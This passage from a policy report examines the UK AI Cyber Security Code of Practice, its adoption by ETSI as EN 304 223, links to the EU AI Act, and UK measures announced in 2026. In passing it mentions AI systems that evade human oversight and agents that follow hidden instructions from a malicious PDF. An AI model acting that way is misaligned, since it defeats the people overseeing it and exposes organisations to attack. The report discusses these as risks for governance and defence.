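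Provisions 4.1 to 4.3 fit agents less well. Provision 4.3 applies only where an organisation uses human oversight as a control, so a firm that lets an agent make payments without human approval does not breach it. The firm would still have to justify the arrangement under the general duties to manage risk, but it could point out that 4.1 is only a recommendation.

Oversight is also harder when a person has to follow a long series of actions rather than read a single answer. Someone who must approve every step may soon stop reading. Sotiropoulos warns against designs that train people to click "approve", and recommends testing how accurately reviewers judge the system's outputs. He also matches the type of oversight to the harm an action could do. A chatbot may book appointments or order office supplies by itself, since someone can cancel them, but a person must approve a personalised package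 before it goes to a customer. That distinction would suit agents better than the general wording of 4.1, but it appears only in the optional Implementation Guide.

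## From the Code to a European standard, and its use since

DSIT published the Code and the Implementation Guide on 31 January 2025 and submitted both to ETSI, more than four months later than it had first planned. ETSI's committee on securing AI published a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December. Both keep the Code's 13 principles. ETSI (2025) announced the specification on 23 April and counted "72 trackable principles" under the 13, the same as the number of provisions in the Code.

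### A specification, then a standard

A Technical Specification and a European Standard can contain identical requirements, but the approval process differs. An ETSI committee can adopt a specification itself, normally by consensus among the member organisations taking part. A European Standard also has to pass a vote of national standards bodies, which must then adopt it in their own countries.

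ETSI put a draft of EN 304 223 to a combined public enquiry and vote from 8 September to 8 December 2025. It adopted the final text, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), on the day the vote closed and announced it on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026).

National bodies had until 31 March 2026 to announce the standard. By 30 September 2026 they had to publish it as a national standard or endorse it, and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Some acted well before then. Estonia's version of ETSI's text took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published the text in January 2026.

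These deadlines apply to standards bodies, not companies. A company has to meet EN 304 223 only if a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it, so the word "shall" in the European Standard is no more binding on companies than it was in the Code. Estonia's catalogue lists "None" in its field for directives or regulations linked to the standard.

### What ETSI changed

ETSI kept nearly all the provisions word for word. Most of its changes removed references to the UK. The standard defines End-users as employees and "consumers" rather than "UK consumers", so foreign customers who use a British retailer's chatbot count as End-users under the standard but not under the Code. ETSI also removed the references to DSIT's codes on software and cyber governance, and the guidance on firms that only resell models.

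ETSI also widened the System Operator role to include organisations responsible for an AI system's "ongoing maintenance", which could cover a contractor that looks after a system someone else installed.

The most useful change ETSI made between the specification and the European Standard was to move 21 outside documents to a list of optional reading. The specification had listed them as "necessary for the application" of the text, which, read strictly, would have made a short baseline very long. They included ISO/IEC 27001, which companies have to buy, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a company policy that has little to do with securing a small firm's chatbot.

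Several mistakes remained, including the faulty definition of "affected entities" and the badly worded provision on sharing ownership of a model. The definition of End-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", although the text is no longer a code. ETSI also seems to have swapped two cross-references it added. The one for details on securing data points to the supply chain principle, and the one for provisions on open source points to the infrastructure principle. None of these mistakes is serious for a company that reads the text sensibly, but they suggest that few reviewers had tried to apply it line by line, even though it had gone through a committee twice, a public enquiry and a national vote.

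The UK now has two slightly different texts, the Code and ETSI's version of it. On the Code's web page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the UK government promises to update the Code and the Implementation Guide to mirror ETSI's versions. In January 2026 the trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the update would come "soon". In May 2026 the government's page still listed no update. A buyer who writes these requirements into a contract should specify which text applies.

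### The companion documents

Three other ETSI documents accompany the standard.

The guide, TR 104 128, grew out of the Implementation Guide. ETSI had promised case studies for small and medium-sized firms. By January 2026, techUK was listing the guide among ETSI's existing documents. It is a Technical Report, a type of ETSI document that contains no requirements, so its examples are optional.

TS 104 216 covers conformance assessment, or how to check whether an AI system meets the provisions. EN 304 223 refers to it as though it were already available, but techUK described it in January 2026 as still in development. It matters more than the guide for anyone who wants certification, because without an agreed method, two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same company meets a loosely worded provision such as 5.4.2, on model weights.

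TR 104 159 will apply the principles to generative AI. ETSI called it "upcoming" in January 2026 and said it would cover deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright. Of these, only confidentiality is clearly within the Code's subject. A perfectly secure model can produce a convincing deepfake, and DSIT had left such harms to other teams. ETSI also promised "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary, which is hard to reconcile with its choice of a Technical Report.

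### The standard and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

EN 304 223 gives no such presumption, though a buyer might assume it does because it is called a European Standard. A standard becomes harmonised only if a standards body writes it at the request of the European Commission and the EU then cites it in its Official Journal. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies that the EU recognises besides ETSI, and their joint committee, JTC 21, took on the work. In TR 104 065, a comparison of its work with the Act, ETSI (2025) stated that it was not preparing harmonised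 standards and that its AI security committee had not started any work specifically to answer the request.

The standard could still gain some legal weight indirectly. ETSI and JTC 21 can send experts to each other's meetings, and ETSI saw nothing to stop JTC 21 from citing its documents. ETSI also suggested that TS 104 223 could help with the voluntary codes of conduct that the Act encourages, which is a more natural use for a text that began as a voluntary code.

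ETSI matched each of the 13 principles to articles of the Act. Some matches are close, such as Principle 2, on secure design, and Article 15, on cyber security, where ETSI considered its own provisions much more detailed than the Act's. Principle 4 fits less well with Article 14. The article requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, whereas the principle only recommends building in the ability to oversee a system. A company could meet every requirement in Principle 4 and still break Article 14. ETSI cautioned that following one of its documents does not guarantee conformity with the matching article.

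ETSI also noted that Article 14 might keep some autonomous systems, particularly AI agents, off the market. It thought functional safety, the engineering discipline of keeping a system safe when parts of it fail, might allow "reasonable oversight" without a person involved in every decision. ETSI said this needed further study, so the standard does not yet offer guidance on it to companies that deploy agents.

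ETSI added notes to EN 304 223 to help companies identify their role under the EU AI Act. Developers can be "providers" when they put a system on the market or into service. System Operators can be "deployers", and can become providers if they change the system. The notes are useful because the Act gives providers the heavier duties, but a company still has to work out its legal role from the Act itself.

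### The precedent of connected devices

The UK had taken a voluntary code through ETSI before. In October 2018 the government published 13 guidelines for makers of internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras, toys and smart speakers. ETSI turned them into a specification, TS 103 645, in February 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Finland and Singapore used ETSI's work in labelling schemes for secure products before the UK made any requirements compulsory.

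The government continued to find serious weaknesses in products on sale, and in 2019 it consulted on making the most basic guidelines mandatory. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024:

- Manufacturers may not give every product the same default password or one that is easy to guess.
- They must publish a way for people to report security flaws.
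- They must state how long a product will receive security updates.

The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Ministers based the legal duties on only three of the 2018 code's 13 guidelines and let manufacturers comply by meeting the matching provisions of EN 303 645. The code asked manufacturers to keep software updated, but the law only requires them to say how long they will do so, however short the period. The duties became enforceable five and a half years after the code was published. techUK's estimate of about eight years presumably includes the preparation before 2018.

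The European Standard for AI security came sooner, in a little over 10 months rather than 20. A few of its provisions would also be easy to turn into law. Provision 6.4, on publishing a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, closely resembles one of the duties on device makers. An inspector could check whether a Developer had released hashes for its model files.

Most of the provisions would be much harder to enforce than a ban on shared default passwords, which an inspector can discover in minutes. Deciding whether an AI system has only the permissions it needs "for functionality" requires knowledge of the business and some judgement. Responsibility is also harder to assign. A smart camera has a manufacturer and a point of sale, but a chatbot may combine one company's model with another's software and a third's data, and any of them may change after launch.

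The device standard had a published test specification before Parliament passed the Act, but the AI equivalent was unfinished in January 2026. For devices, ministers could also cite insecure products on sale as evidence that voluntary guidelines were not enough. A similar case for AI would need evidence of how companies had responded to the Code, so DSIT's plan to monitor uptake is important.

### Signs of use

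ETSI's rules require national standards bodies to adopt EN 304 223, so their adoption of it is little evidence of demand. In January 2026, after the standard was published, DSIT was looking to raise awareness of it and broaden its adoption across industry, according to techUK, which suggests the department was still looking for users.

Companies can follow a voluntary code without telling anyone, so DSIT would have to ask them whether they do. Repeating its 2024 business survey would allow a rough comparison, but DSIT would also need to ask about particular provisions. Otherwise it might count firms that had only heard of the Code as following it.

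The online standards shop iTeh lists ETSI EN 304 223 and advertises "accredited certification bodies for this standard" beside it, including the BSI Group and Bureau Veritas. These are sponsored listings and don't show that either firm has certified an AI system against the standard. An assessor could already compare a company's practices with the provisions, but a certificate would mean more once assessors shared a method.

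The standard's international reach is also uncertain. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) called it the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole AI lifecycle. ETSI has more than 900 members from over 60 countries, and in September 2025 it notified a study group at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, of the draft. ETSI also said that the national vote gave the standard "a broader international scope". But the national bodies that vote on ETSI's standards are European, so the vote does not show that the US and China would accept a European text, which one techUK member doubted. ETSI acknowledged that, in European law, "international standards" come only from the ITU, the ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. ETSI wants countries elsewhere to adopt its European standards, and the connected-devices standard shows that some may.

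### UK policy by late 2026

While the Code remained voluntary, the government sought binding rules for organisations that provide essential services, such as hospitals and utilities. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would strengthen these organisations' duties and extend them to data centres and some IT suppliers. Any duties an AI company had under the bill would depend on the service it provides, not simply on the fact that it develops AI.

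On 12 October 2026 the government announced measures on AI risks, described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The measures combine protection of AI systems with protection against those systems, which DSIT had treated separately in 2024.

| Measure | What it would protect |
|---|---|
| Use frontier AI to find and fix weaknesses in government systems | Mainly ordinary systems, with AI as the tool |
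| Explore stronger rules for essential services through the Bill and the wider regime | Essential services, including from AI systems that evade human oversight |
| Prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents | Both, since an agent may malfunction or an attacker may take it over |
| Look at how to identify and report near misses | Both, depending on which events count |
| Evaluate the latest models at the AI Security Institute | Mainly the public, from what the models can do |
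| Support AI verification, which checks claims about how companies develop and test AI | Potentially both |

The first measure had achieved the most. Two pilots had already helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities across government systems. This work is useful, but it does not protect a department's own chatbot from a malicious PDF.

Reporting near misses could do more for the Code by supplying the practical evidence that DSIT lacked in 2024. If operators had to report an agent that followed hidden instructions, even when someone stopped it in time, DSIT's successors could learn which provisions help. The government said it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures. The benefit for AI security depends heavily on those details, because a system that recorded only major disruption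 to a hospital would miss most of the attacks the Code addresses.

Independent verification of developers' claims about testing could help buyers such as councils, which would otherwise each have to check those claims alone. The government promised more details of its support in the following months.

The four headline measures in the announcement did not include the law that Labour had promised for the companies developing the most powerful models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". He appealed to those companies: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

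Responsibility within government also appears to have moved. The Cabinet Office issued the October announcement with the AI Security Institute, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), but without DSIT. DCMS had published the 2018 code for connected devices and was responsible for digital policy until the government created DSIT in February 2023. If cyber policy has returned to DCMS, that department is now also responsible for DSIT's promises to update the Code and monitor its uptake.
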